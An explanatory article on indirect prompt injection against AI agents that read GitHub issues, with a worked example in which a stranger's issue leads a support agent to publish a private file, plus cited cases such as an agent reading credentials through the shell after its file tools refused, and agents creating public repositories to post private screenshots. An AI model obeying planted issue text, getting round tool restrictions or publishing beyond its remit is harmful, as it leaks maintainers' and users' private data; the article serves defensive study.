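# Prompt injection through issue text in AI agents that can read files and post publicly

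## What are issues, agents and prompt injection?

Prompt injection is an attack on software built around a language model, a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. The attacker writes instructions into text that the model will process, and the model follows them as if they came from the people who run it. Many software projects are exposed to this attack because they now let AI agents read bug reports from strangers, open files and reply in public. A stranger can file a report with instructions for the agent to open a private file and post its contents publicly.

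### Repositories, issues and workflows

GitHub is a website where people store and develop software together. Nakibly and Babo (2026), in *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?*, argue that more privileged agents probably read more untrusted text on GitHub than anywhere else. Each project on GitHub is stored in a repository, which holds its files and the history of every change to them. Anyone can view a public repository, even without an account, but only the owner and the collaborators the owner names can view a private one.

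An issue is a report, request or question attached to a repository. According to GitHub's glossary, anyone with an account can file an issue on a public repository, and the project's collaborators moderate it afterwards. Each issue has its own discussion thread, where people reply with comments. A pull request is a proposed change to the project's files, which collaborators accept or reject. It also has a discussion thread. The people who manage a repository are called its maintainers.

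Projects automate much of the routine work around issues with workflows. A workflow is a job that runs when an event occurs, such as a new issue or pull request, and the project defines it in a file in the repository. It runs on a machine called a runner. GitHub starts a fresh virtual machine for each run unless the project supplies its own runner. One example in GitHub's introduction to workflows is labeling every new issue, which a simple script can do without AI.

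Workflows need credentials to do useful work. A token is a credential that lets its holder act on the platform with a fixed set of permissions. GitHub creates a token named GITHUB_TOKEN at the start of every workflow job. It works only in the repository that contains the workflow and expires when the job ends. A person can also create an access token for their own account, to use in place of a password, and that token can cover several repositories, including private ones. A secret is a sensitive value, such as the key to a cloud service, that a project stores with GitHub for its workflows. According to GitHub's *Secrets*, a workflow can read a secret only if the workflow file explicitly includes it, and the runner blanks out any secret that a job prints to its log.

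### The agent loop

An agent is a language model that works in a loop, choosing tools to call and reading their results. A tool can be a command that lists a folder, a function that opens a file or a request that posts a comment. The model itself only produces text. Everything else falls to the harness, the software around the model that builds its input, runs its tools and enforces permissions. Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes the cycle for Codex CLI, OpenAI's coding agent:

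1. The harness assembles an input, the prompt, from its standing instructions, a list of available tools and the user's request.
2. Software converts the prompt into tokens, whole numbers that stand for words or pieces of words, and the model generates further tokens from them. (These tokens have nothing to do with the credentials of the same name.)
3. If the output asks for a tool call, the harness runs the tool, appends the result to the prompt and queries the model again.
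4. If the output is an ordinary message, the loop ends and the user gets the message.

Anthropic's documentation for its agent, Claude Code, describes a user asking for a fix to some failing tests. The model first requests the command that runs the tests, and the result lists three failures. It then requests two files, edits one and runs the tests again. They pass, and the model writes a closing message. Nobody told it which files to open. Each result shaped the next call, which is why people use agents. It also means that whoever writes a tool result has some influence over what the agent does next.

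That influence continues in later steps. GitHub's *The agent loop*, which covers the company's Copilot CLI, says that every call to the model includes the system prompt, the user's message and all earlier tool calls and results. In Codex, each new prompt within a turn begins with the previous prompt, unchanged. An issue that the agent reads in its first step is therefore still in the input when the model picks its tenth tool call, unless the harness has replaced the older part of a long conversation with a summary.

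The harness, however, controls whether a call runs. In Claude Code, the operator can list tools that run without approval and tools that never run. When the harness blocks a call, the model receives a rejection message instead of a result.

Many tools reach the agent through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting AI applications to outside data and services. Anthropic's *Introducing the Model Context Protocol* explains that developers make data or functions available through an MCP server, and AI applications connect to it as clients. Codex lists an MCP server's tools alongside its built-in command-line tool, so the model can request a GitHub issue in much the same way as a local file. However, Bolin points out that the Codex sandbox, which restricts access to files and the network, covers only the command-line tool that Codex supplies, so MCP servers have to enforce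 their own limits.

### Levels of trust in one stream of text

The prompt mixes text from several authors, and the operator has good reason to trust some of them more than others. Model makers try to convey this with roles, which are labels that mark who is speaking. Bolin lists the roles in OpenAI's interface from highest to lowest priority: system, developer, user, assistant. Agents also need a role for tool output. According to *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (2026), the model is meant to use tool output as information but not follow instructions in it.

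Four parts of the input matter for issues.

| Part of the input | Usual author | Intended weight | How a stranger's text can get in |
|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt | The maker or operator of the harness | Highest | Ordinarily it cannot |
| Operator-level file, such as CLAUDE.md or AGENTS.md | The project's maintainers | Standing guidance from the project | The harness loads a version that came with a stranger's pull request |
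| User turn | A person typing, or a workflow's prepared prompt | A request to carry out | The workflow pastes the issue into the prompt |
| Tool result | Whoever wrote the file, web page or issue | Information only | The agent fetches the issue with a tool |

The same issue can arrive at two different levels of authority, depending on how the project set up its agent. The second row is unusual. *GitInject* (Isbarov, Suleymanov and colleagues, 2026) tested agents that review pull requests and found that the harness could load a configuration file from the contribution under review and treat it as the owner's instructions. The paper calls this operator-level text, and it carries more authority than anything in the body of an issue.

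In practice, these levels don't always match message roles. Anthropic's harness returns tool results to the model in messages labeled as user messages. Codex gathers standing instructions from several sources and puts them in a message with the user role. "Operator-level" therefore describes how much weight the harness's designers intend the text to have, and the message role used for that text varies by product.

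Role markers don't guarantee that a model will ignore instructions in an issue. Suppose a workflow's prompt asks the agent to choose a label for the issue below, and the issue follows. The model receives the operator's sentence, the stranger's paragraphs and the role markers as one series of numbers, called tokens. Training teaches the model to give more weight to some roles than to others, but no separate program checks that it does.

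*Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, by David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, compares prompt injection with an older attack. Attackers used to type commands in SQL, the language of database queries, into web forms, and the database would run them. Programmers solved this with parameterised queries, which send the command and the user's input to the database separately, so the input can never run as a command. A language model can't separate them this way, because it only predicts the next token from the text so far. Developers can filter for suspicious text, train models to favour the operator's instructions or mark which passages are data. David C argues that these methods all try to add a distinction between instructions and data to a technology that has none, and that prompt injection may never be fixed as completely as SQL injection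 was.

This argument is based on how the models work and doesn't establish how often a given model will obey a given text, which can change. Isbarov and colleagues describe leading models as increasingly resistant to instructions in the body of an issue or pull request, and they chose operator-level files as an attack route partly because those files bypass this resistance. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* attributes the attacks that still work to the model mistaking low-privilege text for text from a higher role, a confusion that predicts which attacks succeed. An operator can therefore make a model less likely to obey a stranger, but should not rely on the model's judgement as they would on a permission check.

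### Direct and indirect prompt injection

The term "prompt injection" dates from 2022. In the direct form, the attacker gives the system instructions themselves, for instance by typing a message that tells a chatbot to disregard its operator. Isbarov and colleagues credit Perez and Ribeiro with early work on this form in 2022. They credit Greshake and colleagues with extending it to the indirect form in 2023, when they demonstrated attacks on Bing Chat, Microsoft's search chatbot, and on code-completion services.

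Indirect prompt injection means placing instructions in content that an agent reads during its work, so that the agent follows the content's author instead of its operator. The attacker doesn't need access to the AI system. In David C's example, a job applicant hides a sentence in a CV telling the recruiter's model to approve the applicant for interview.

*Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* instead calls an injection direct if it arrives through the user channel and indirect if it arrives through the tool channel. For most systems this agrees with the definition based on who wrote the text. But when a workflow pastes an issue into the user turn, an injection in it counts as direct under the channel definition, even though an outsider wrote it. Classifying by author makes more sense for issues, because the person who filed the issue is an outsider whichever channel it arrives through, and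 the operator never meant the agent to follow their instructions.

Nakibly and Babo make the same point by asking who writes a text and whose agent reads it. Maintainers write a repository's README, its introductory page, and visitors' agents read it, so hostile text there would harm visitors. Anyone can write an issue, but the maintainers' agents read it, so hostile text there would harm the maintainers. Security engineers call an agent in this position a confused deputy, meaning a component that someone without its privileges can steer into using them on their behalf.

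### Which agents read issues, and what starts them

Nakibly and Babo sort the agents on GitHub into four kinds. Triage agents label new issues, spot duplicates and set priorities. Review agents comment on pull requests and may approve them. Continuous-integration agents run inside the automated jobs that build and test a project's code. They have a command line and often have access to tokens and secrets. Coding agents read issues and files to write requested changes, and run either in a developer's editor or on a remote server. Agents of all four kinds commonly hold a GitHub token.

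What starts an agent matters a great deal to an attacker. A developer might ask an assistant, connected to GitHub through MCP, to go through a project's open issues. The attacker then has to wait for such a request, the developer may be watching, and the harness can require approval before a risky step. But the assistant works with the developer's own access, which may include files on their computer and every private repository their token covers.

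An event-driven agent needs no such request. The workflow starts when an issue arrives, so the attacker chooses when it runs. Microsoft's threat-intelligence researchers describe a repository where a bot interpreted each new issue as soon as a user opened it. The bot could search the repository, read its files and open a pull request, with no outside oversight of the steps in between. The researchers also note that a workflow's configuration is stored in the repository, so on a public project anyone can look up what the agent can do before writing an issue. The private data at risk is mainly the credentials on the runner, because a public repository's files are already public. These credentials include the job's own token, the API key for the AI model, and any other secrets the project has passed in.

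Such set-ups are common. Isbarov and colleagues report that a GitHub search in September 2026 returned roughly 30,300 workflow files mentioning Anthropic's ready-made agent for GitHub, 2,200 mentioning OpenAI's and 1,600 mentioning Google's. These file counts do not measure how many of the agents a stranger can trigger, or how many also have what the programmer and writer Simon Willison named the lethal trifecta: private data, untrusted content and a way to communicate externally.

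A remote coding agent that a maintainer assigns to an issue and then leaves to work alone falls between the two arrangements. A project can also require a maintainer to approve each run of an event-driven agent. Isbarov and colleagues treat this as a different kind of deployment, because withholding approval blocks the attack but also denies the contributor the automated service, while granting it exposes the agent to the attack again. The maintainer who approves a run has seen the issue as GitHub displays it, but the agent may receive text that the page does not show.

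## How does a stranger's issue lead an agent to publish private files?

Even an issue with no hidden text can lead an agent to publish a private file without breaking any of its operator's rules. For example, suppose a small project makes a note-taking program and runs a support agent that replies to new issues. The agent has three tools: `read_issue` returns the text of an issue in the project's repository, `read_file` returns a file from a folder of support material, and `post_comment` adds a reply to an issue.

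Before each run, the workflow copies the folder from the project's private storage onto the runner. The folder holds a user guide, a list of known bugs and a file named `private-notes.txt`, whose only line is "Private: dummy entry for testing". The line is harmless, but the project has marked it private and outsiders can't open the file. The workflow file is public and lists the files it copies, so anyone can learn their names.

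A stranger files issue 41, which is mostly a believable bug report about exports that fail when a note's title contains an accented letter. The last sentence asks for the contents of `private-notes.txt` in the reply. Leading models increasingly ignore requests like this, but in this example the model complies.

### Four calls

The new issue starts the workflow. The harness builds an input from the descriptions of the three tools, a short user turn with the new issue's number, and the system prompt, which tells the agent to answer support questions using the folder. The stranger wrote none of this input. The model requests `read_issue` for issue 41. The harness checks that the tool is on the agent's list and that the number belongs to an issue in this repository, then runs the call. The call is a normal part of the job, since the agent can't answer an issue without reading it.

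The input now also contains the full text of the issue, as a tool result. The model requests `read_file` for the list of known bugs, where a human support worker would also look. The harness checks that the tool is on the tool list and that the path is inside the support folder.

The harness adds the list of known bugs, which has an entry about accented letters, to the model's input. The model then follows the issue's last sentence and requests `read_file` for `private-notes.txt`. The harness applies the same check, and the call passes for the same reason. In the log, both calls look like a support agent opening a file in the support folder.

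The model's input now contains the dummy line, the issue, the bug list and the operator's instructions. The model writes a reply that explains how to work around the export bug and ends with the dummy line, then requests `post_comment` for issue 41. The harness checks that the tool is on the list of allowed tools and that the comment is for the issue that started the run. Both checks pass, because the agent's whole purpose is to reply to that issue. The comment appears on the public page, the model produces a closing message, and the workflow reports success.

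GitHub's documentation includes a workflow with a similar structure. A new issue starts an AI assistant, which analyzes the title and description and posts at most two comments. This limit doesn't prevent a leak, because one comment is enough.

Many harnesses check little more than the invented one. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (Mellafe Zuvic, 2026) separates capability gating, which decides which tools an agent has, from per-call authorization, which decides whether a particular call with particular values may go ahead. Mellafe Zuvic read the public source code of three agent toolkits (LangChain/LangGraph, LlamaIndex and Stripe's) and found that all three have capability gating, but none authorizes the values in each call by default. In a test with mock payment tools, LangChain's standard code carried out a request to send a merchant's payouts to an attacker's account because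 the account name was well-formed text. Similarly, the invented harness accepts `private-notes.txt` because it is a valid path in a permitted folder. The audit covers only defaults. Developers can add the missing check themselves, and the paper promotes its author's own tool for doing so.

Claude Code has more elaborate rules, but its default settings would also allow the read. According to Anthropic's *Configure permissions*, it needs approval for most shell commands and for file edits, but not for reading files in the folder where the user launched it. In manual mode, according to newer Anthropic documentation, it asks before reading files outside that folder. These defaults depend on a file's location, so Claude Code treats a private file in the support folder the same as the user guide unless the operator writes a rule to block it.

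### The two crossings

The failure is visible only when you look at the agent's calls together. Untrusted text influenced the agent's choice to read the private file `private-notes.txt`, and the agent's reply then put private data on a public page. Both steps crossed the trust boundary between the project and the public, the first by letting an instruction in and the second by letting data out.

The harness checked each call against fixed rules and didn't track where the values in the call came from. The path `private-notes.txt` came from the issue, but it would have looked the same if the operator had supplied it. The harness received the comment as a single piece of text, although it combined the model's own explanation with a line from a private file. Only the model had the whole history in its input.

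Operators can't simply stop issue text from influencing which files an agent reads, because a support agent needs the issue to find the relevant files. In the example, the stranger's bug report also led the agent to the list of known bugs, as it should have. Operators can decide which files an issue may lead the agent to read, but no one made that decision here, and the private file was in the same folder as the others.

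### The confused deputy

Security engineers knew this pattern long before language models existed. *The Confused Deputy*, by the operating-system designer Norm Hardy, named it and tells a "nearly true story" from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare had a compiler, a program that translates source code into a form the machine can run. The compiler had permission to write files in its home directory so that it could record statistics about its own use. Users could also name a file to receive debugging output.

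The company's billing file was in that same directory. One user gave its name as the destination for the debugging output. Because the compiler had permission to write there, the operating system let it overwrite the file, and the billing information was lost. The user had no permission to write to that file, but the compiler used its own permission on the user's behalf.

Hardy traces the problem to the compiler, which "serves two masters". It had authority from the company for the statistics and from the user for the debugging output, but it had no way to specify which one it was using for a given file. Similarly, the support agent uses the project's authority to read the folder and post replies when it fulfils a request from someone who has no right to read the folder.

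Hardy also explains why listing exceptions is a poor remedy. Engineers could have made the compiler refuse the billing file by name, but the directory held other sensitive files. They would have had to update the list whenever someone added another. The rules for opening a file at Tymshare eventually needed fourteen "ands" and "ors". Hardy preferred capabilities, which combine the name of a file with the permission to use it. The user would have had to give the compiler a capability for the output file, and the user had none for the billing file.

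This remedy suits the compiler because separate pieces of code produce its statistics and its debugging output, so a programmer can attach a different authority to each. In an agent, one model produces every call from one stretch of text, whether the operator or the issue prompted the call. David C, who doubts that prompt injection will ever be fully fixed, therefore calls language models "inherently confusable" deputies. *Silent Egress* (2026) instead attributes an agent's confusion to the difficulty of working out what its legitimate user meant, whereas the compiler was confused about which of two parties it was serving. For example, the support agent's operator told it to help people who file issues, but did not specify whether that includes quoting a file.

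*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) adds that the hostile request now arrives inside a document or message rather than as an explicit command, and that authority can pass through several programs. In its example, a user asks an agent to summarize invoices from an inbox, and one message requests a payment. The agent forwards that request to a second agent that handles finances but leaves out the restriction that the task is read-only. The payment service receives a valid credential and pays. It can confirm who is calling, but it cannot detect that a stranger's email prompted the call.

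### Why the attacker needs so little

In the example, the stranger submits the instruction through the project's issue form. The project's agent opens the file with its own permissions and posts the result on the project's page, where the stranger can read it by reloading the page. The stranger doesn't steal a password, install malicious software or run a server to receive the stolen files, as an intruder does in the usual picture of a data theft.

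The stranger never holds a credential. *Delegation Without Trust* (2026) lists the confused deputy separately from token theft, in which an attacker copies a credential and uses it from somewhere else. Defences against theft, such as tokens that expire after one job, don't address the confused deputy, because the agent uses its token during that job. Scanning for malicious software doesn't help either, because the attack works even when every tool is trustworthy. Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025) emphasizes this point about a similar leak through GitHub's own MCP server.

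Limits on network traffic can also fail to stop this leak. GitHub's *Agent of the Day* (2026) describes a triage agent whose firewall only allows outbound connections to github.com and some approved defaults. A firewall like this blocks an agent from sending a file to an attacker's server, but it wouldn't by itself stop a leak through a comment, since comments go to github.com.

The attacker needs an account, a guess at what the agent can read, and a model that complies. The request and the reply both appear on a public page that shows which account filed the issue, so the attack is visible and anyone can read the leaked text.

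### Where a person could step in

If a developer were watching the run in the example, the harness could ask for approval before the agent reads `private-notes.txt` or before it posts the reply. The first prompt would show only a file name, and real file names are often less revealing than this one. Under Claude Code's default rules, described above, this read would not trigger a prompt.

When the agent posts the comment, the call contains the private line. A careful reader could spot it if the prompt shows the whole comment and the reader knows the line is private. The line is easy to miss because it comes at the end of a useful answer to a real question.

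People are not very good at checking permission prompts. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of them. Most of those requests are probably harmless, so the approval rate alone is weak evidence. In an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, the company replaced the text of one permission prompt during a coding session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) blocked it. The share was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more earlier prompts.

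The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than a real maintainer, and Anthropic published the figures to support replacing manual approval with an automated check. But the planted command was clearly dangerous, and a line of private text inside a helpful comment would probably be harder to notice. Invariant Labs also notes that Claude Desktop, Anthropic's desktop app, asks before each tool call by default, but that many users choose "Always Allow" and stop watching.

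An event-driven agent has nobody to ask when a stranger files an issue, and the maintainers may be asleep. GitHub describes its own triage agent as having "no human in the loop".

According to Anthropic, when Claude Code runs with nobody to answer permission prompts, it denies any tool call that would have triggered one unless a rule or an automated check has already allowed it. But a support agent can't do its job unless its operator allows reading and posting in advance, and the leak uses those same two tools. The operator gives that approval before the issue exists, so it covers whatever text the agent later writes.

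### What the attack needs

The leak depends on four conditions, and it fails if any one of them does.

| Condition | What happens if it fails |
|---|---|
| The agent reads the issue | The stranger's sentence never enters the model's input. The file stays private, but the reporter gets no help with the bug. |
| The model obeys the instruction | The agent answers the bug report and leaves the file alone. The stranger can try again with different wording. |
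| The agent can read the file | The harness returns an error or a rejection. The reply may still reveal that the file exists. |
| Outsiders can see the post | The private line ends up in a draft or a private log. The stranger learns nothing unless someone publishes it later. |

Public projects have trouble keeping their agents from reading strangers' issues. GitHub's framework for AI workflows has a "lockdown mode" that can hide issues from the agent if they were written by people without permission to change the repository. But GitHub's *Meet the Workflows* (2026) names issue triage on public repositories as one of the rare cases where a maintainer might turn it off, because strangers' issues are the ones that need sorting.

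An operator can't rely on the model to refuse malicious instructions every time. Willison (2025) points out in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* that these systems don't do exactly the same thing every time. If a model followed the instructions in one malicious issue out of a hundred, and each attempt were independent, the chance of at least one leak in 100 attempts would be 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. Real attempts aren't fully independent, and a hundred strange issues would probably attract attention, but a single refusal is still weak evidence that the model will refuse the next attempt.

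The file condition is different because the harness can enforce it whatever the model produces. If the workflow had never copied `private-notes.txt` onto the runner, no wording in an issue could have made the agent publish it. The stranger could still have influenced the agent in other ways, such as getting it to post false advice under the project's name.

An agent's output can reach outsiders through channels other than the comment tool. The invented agent has only one way to send text out, so its operator could hold each reply as a draft until a maintainer had read it. Many real agents have several. Willison notes that a tool can pass data to an attacker by making a web request, loading an image or offering a link for someone to click. If an operator reviews every comment but leaves one of these channels open, data can still reach outsiders.

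## Why is the combination of the three capabilities the hazard?

The support agent in the example leaked a private file because it could read a stranger's issue, open the project's folder and post in public. Operators have good reasons to grant each of these capabilities, and no single one is enough for a stranger to steal data. In June 2025, Willison named the combination the lethal trifecta: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and an ability to communicate externally that an attacker could use to steal the data. He argues that an attacker can easily trick an agent with all three into fetching private data and sending it out.

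Simon Willison lists 17 products and features in which this kind of attack worked, from ChatGPT in April 2023 to GitHub's MCP server and GitLab's chatbot in 2025. The vendors promptly fixed almost all of them, usually by closing the route that the stolen data took. Their models could still read hostile text and private data, but the data no longer leaked. This is decent evidence that the attack needs all three capabilities. The list includes only attacks that worked, so it doesn't show how often attackers try or fail.

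### The trifecta and the Agents Rule of Two

Meta turned this idea into a design rule in October 2025. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) lists three properties:

- A: the agent can process untrustworthy inputs.
- B: the agent can access sensitive systems or private data.
- C: the agent can change state or communicate externally.

Until researchers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have at most two of the three capabilities in one session. A new session starts with an input that contains nothing from the previous one. If a task needs all three in one session, the agent should at least be supervised, either by a person who approves its actions or by another reliable check.

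Meta also took inspiration from Chromium, the open-source project behind Google's Chrome browser. Since 2019, Chromium's security guidelines have limited developers to combining at most two of untrustworthy inputs, an unsafe programming language and high privilege. In August 2025, before Meta published its rule, Willison noted in *30 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”* that Chromium's rule was similar to his own idea.

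The main difference between the trifecta and Meta's rule is that Meta's property C includes changing state, which means altering something that lasts, such as a file, a database record or a setting. Property B is also wider than Willison's "private data" because it includes sensitive systems. Suppose an agent reads strangers' issues and merges changes into a public program that thousands of people install. It falls outside the trifecta because it has no private data, but it has all three of Meta's properties if the program's code counts as a sensitive system, as it should. Willison (2025), in *Prompt injection*, welcomed the wider rule because his own covers only data theft.

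Willison tells people who connect their own tools to avoid the combination, whereas Meta permits it under supervision. Most testers in Anthropic's experiment approved a dangerous command, which suggests that a person clicking "approve" is weak supervision. Meta acknowledges that a design can satisfy its rule and still fail when a user blindly confirms a warning.

### Removing one capability at a time

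Meta illustrates its rule with a hypothetical assistant called Email-Bot. A spam email tells the bot to collect the private contents of its user's inbox and forward them to the attacker. The attack fails if the bot reads only email from trusted senders, because it never receives the instruction. It also fails if the bot has no sensitive data, for instance because it runs in a test environment. And it fails if the bot can write only to trusted recipients, or if a person checks each draft before it goes out.

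The same test applies to an agent that handles issues. In this table, the attacker is a stranger who can file issues but has no other access to the project.

| Reads untrusted text | Reads private data | Publishes | What the attacker can still do |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | No | Nothing through the agent |
| Yes | No | No | Mislead whoever reads the agent's internal reports, or run up its costs |
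| No | Yes | No | Nothing through the agent |
| No | No | Yes | Nothing by filing issues, although the agent may post mistakes of its own |
| Yes | Yes | No | Influence which private files the agent reads and what it tells maintainers about them |
| Yes | No | Yes | Get false statements, spam or a favourable review posted under the project's name |
| No | Yes | Yes | Copy any private data that the agent publishes by mistake, without being able to choose it |
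| Yes | Yes | Yes | Choose private data and get the agent to publish it |

A stranger can steal data of their choice only in the last row. Meta describes the theft as a chain from A to B to C, and a design that breaks the chain at any point is safe from this attack.

Meta says that an agent can safely move from one pair of properties to another within a session. In its example, an agent starts by browsing the internet without access to internal systems. The harness then permanently disables the agent's communication and gives it access to those systems. Any hostile text from the web is still in the model's input, but the agent can no longer send anything out. Restoring communication later would give the agent all three properties, even if the harness had closed the internal systems again, because the private data would still be in the input. Operators therefore have to consider what the agent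 has already read as well as what it can currently open.

### Tools that do more than their names suggest

The table is useful only if the operator puts an agent in the right row, and the names of tools and settings can be misleading. A shell, the command line an agent uses to run a project's tests, can supply all three capabilities. One command can download a web page, another can print a private file, and a third can send that file to an outside server. Unless the harness restricts the shell's access to files and the network, an operator who grants it for testing has granted everything in the last row.

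Rules for one tool may not apply to another. In November 2025 the security company PromptArmor tested Antigravity, Google's coding tool. Antigravity's file-reading tools refused to open a file of credentials, but the model read it through the shell instead, as Willison recounts. The operator needed a rule that blocked access to the file through every tool.

"Read-only" is another misleading name. The holder of a read-only token cannot change anything but can still read everything the token covers, including any password saved in a private repository. The setting therefore limits the third capability but not the second.

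In 2025, researchers at General Analysis described a developer who asks a coding assistant to list the latest support tickets from a database hosted by Supabase. The assistant reaches the database through Supabase's MCP server, using an account that bypasses the usual limits on which rows a user can see. A customer's ticket contains instructions to read a private table of access tokens and copy the contents into the ticket as a new message. The customer can read that message in the support system, so an ordinary database write serves as the publishing channel. Supabase's documentation recommends a read-only mode, which would block that write. But the assistant could still read the private table, and any other tool that sends data out would reopen the leak. Willison still sees "enormous risk" in the read-only configuration.

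Publishing is the hardest of the three capabilities to recognize because so many actions can make data public. Comments do, and on a public project a pull request also shows its title, description and changed files to everyone. Microsoft points out that an agent can leak a credential through a workflow's log if the project has switched on full output. Tools that seem only to fetch information can also send it. The agent in the Notion workspace app had a search tool that also accepted web addresses, and in September 2025 a researcher showed that the agent could put private client data into an address on an attacker's server, which would receive the data as part of the request.

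Links and images can also leak data. An image's address can contain private text, and the reader's software sends that text to the image's server when it displays the picture. Microsoft's Copilot Cowork could email its own user without approval. These messages stayed in the user's inbox, but they could contain images from external sites. Opening one could send data to an attacker because the email display fetched addresses that the agent had written.

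Even labels can leak private data. Suppose an agent applies one label from a fixed list of 32 to each new issue, which conveys at most log₂ 32 = 5 bits. A random 40-character credential made of upper- and lower-case letters and digits has 62⁴⁰ possible values, or about 238 bits, so a stranger would need at least 48 issues to extract it. If the agent can apply any combination of the 32 labels, each issue can convey up to 32 bits, and eight issues would be enough. This would be a poor way to steal a credential, because the model would have to encode it without mistakes while the maintainers failed to notice. A fixed list of labels can therefore leak much less than a comment can. If the agent can also create labels, it can put private text directly into a label's name.

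### Completing the set in reasonable steps

Few operators decide to build an agent with the lethal trifecta. A project might start with an agent that labels issues and can read only public files. Later, a maintainer gives it access to the support folder so that its labels are more accurate. A few months after that, another maintainer adds the comment tool because reporters want replies. Each change solves a real problem, and someone who reviews only the latest change sees an agent gaining an ordinary feature. A reviewer would have to check all of the agent's capabilities together to see that it now has the full trifecta.

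The three capabilities can also be combined across products from different companies. In August 2025, the security research group Zenity Labs described an attack that starts in Zendesk, a customer-support system. Many companies connect Zendesk to Jira, their internal work tracker, so a customer's email automatically becomes a Jira ticket. A developer then asks Cursor, a coding assistant, to look at the ticket. Cursor can read the code on the developer's computer, including any credentials in it, and can request web pages. In Zenity's test, instructions in a support email got Cursor to find a credential and send it to an outside address, at least some of the time.

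The developer had opened a ticket in an internal system and had little reason to think a stranger had written its text. The trust boundary failed where Zendesk's email entered Jira, because nothing marked the ticket's text as coming from outside. Cursor replied that the problem was known and advised users to connect only MCP servers that access trusted content. Willison doubts this is practical, because attackers have so many ways to get text in front of a model.

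GitHub's MCP server has all three capabilities, since it can read public issues, open private repositories and create pull requests. Atlassian's server for Jira can similarly read private work, read public tickets and reply to them. Installing one such server is enough to give an agent all three capabilities.

The three capabilities can also combine across sessions. Anthropic's Claude chat app keeps memories of a user's past conversations, so private data from earlier sessions is available in a new one. The app can also fetch web pages, which exposes it to hostile text. Each fetch sends the page's address to a web server, so a request can carry data out. To prevent such leaks, Anthropic had blocked addresses that the model composed itself. In July 2026 Willison reported that a researcher, Ayush Paul, had found a gap in this protection. The app could follow links on pages it had already fetched,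 so its choice of links could spell out private information. Paul's test site obtained the user's name, home city and employer. Anthropic has since removed the app's ability to follow such links.

Meta's rule counts properties within a session and treats a fresh input as a clean start, which works if nothing passes between sessions. If an agent takes notes on a stranger's issue on Monday and reads them on Tuesday, the stranger's text may influence Tuesday's session even though the agent doesn't reopen the issue. Operators should treat notes based on untrusted text as untrusted too.

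### The screenshot leak of September 2026

Private data can also leak without an attacker. On 29 September 2026 the security company Glow reported in *PixelLeak* that AI coding agents had posted more than 13,000 internal images to more than 900 public GitHub repositories. Glow found that the images came from developers at over 300 organizations. They included a utility company's billing records, a financial firm's withdrawal screen for a named client, and software features that companies hadn't released.

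Each case Glow investigated began with a developer asking an agent to prove that a visual change worked. The reviewers needed to see the screen before and after the change. People can attach images to a pull request in a web browser, but the agents used GitHub's command-line tool, which could not attach images at the time. Some agents put the images in a public repository so the reviewers could see them.

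Glow reproduced this with Claude Code and the Opus 5 model on a private copy of Minesweeper. In its written reasoning, the agent correctly noted that GitHub fetches pull request images anonymously, so an image from a private repository would appear broken. It then created a public repository and uploaded two screenshots. Its developer had allowed it to create repositories, and nobody had ruled out public ones.

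Glow's report doesn't describe any attacker or hostile instruction in these cases. The agents were working on the developers' own requests and chose to use public repositories. Some agents did rely on outside material. In roughly one in three affected organizations, developers used gitshot, an open-source program that uploads code-review screenshots, and at several large organizations the agent found the tool itself. Gitshot does what its users ask, but publicly, and Glow objects that nobody had vetted it.

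At one software vendor, the workaround spread between agents until, within a week, over a dozen agents serving several engineers had saved it as a skill, a reusable set of instructions, to use on every development ticket. The agents uploaded more than a thousand screenshots and recordings, along with descriptions of features weeks or months from release. The security team would have had little warning from monitoring the company's own repositories, since 93% of the cases Glow found involved repositories under an employee's personal username.

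These figures are hard to check. Markovic (2026), in *AI coding agents leaked 13,000 internal company screenshots to public GitHub repos*, notes that Glow did not name the organizations. According to Mynavi News' *AIエージェントがスクショ1万3000枚を公開リポジトリにアップロード* (2026), Glow has not explained how it found and counted the images, or said whether outsiders copied them. Glow also sells security products. The explanation of how the leak happens is stronger evidence than the totals, because anyone with a coding agent and a private test project can check it.

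Access to private data and a way to publish are therefore enough to expose data. Adding untrusted text lets a stranger control what leaks and when. In the screenshot cases, an outsider would have had to find the images and could take only what the agents happened to post. When an agent has all three capabilities, an outsider can ask it for a particular file and knows where the answer will appear.

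Filtering out strangers' text would not have prevented this leak. Meta's example of an agent with properties B and C is an internal coding agent that reads only trusted sources, which is close to what many of these developers were running. Such an agent complies with the Rule of Two, but Meta lists agent mistakes among the threats the rule doesn't cover.

GitHub reduced the need for the workaround on 1 September, when version 2.99.0 of its command-line tool added attachments for pull requests, issues and comments. Attaching files requires permission to write to the repository and doesn't work on GitHub Enterprise Server, the version of GitHub that companies host themselves. The feature gives agents a better way to share images, but it doesn't stop them from creating public repositories.

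Some credential leaks have a similar cause. When a developer lets Claude Code run a command and chooses not to be asked again, the harness saves the exact command, including any password in it, to a settings file in the project folder. The harness has a rule to keep that file out of the project's shared history, but the rule doesn't travel with the project to other computers. Cybernews' *AI agents are leaking their owners' secrets on GitHub* reports that the security company Apiiro found 2,539 secrets in public copies of this file. In 539 of the 1,105 repositories with real secrets, Claude had co-authored the commit (saved change) that included the file. Here one session stored the private data and a later one published it, again without a stranger being involved.

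### Harm that needs no theft

The trifecta describes how data theft happens, but prompt injection can also cause other kinds of harm, without the agent needing to read anything private. In the repository that Microsoft's researchers described, where a bot acted on every new issue, an attacker disguised an issue as a feature request and gave the bot exact steps for changing a documentation page. The bot added invisible malicious code to the page and opened a pull request. Microsoft believes the attacker was practising on a copy of a well-known project. If a maintainer had merged the change, the code could have stolen visitors' login sessions.

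Some review agents can approve pull requests, so a stranger could similarly write text that leads an agent to approve harmful code. If the project merges approved code automatically, that code becomes part of the software.

Even if an agent can only read issues, a stranger can run up its costs. If the agent starts whenever someone files an issue, the stranger can file hundreds, and the project pays for the model's work each time. Neither the trifecta nor the Rule of Two addresses this, but a spending limit does.

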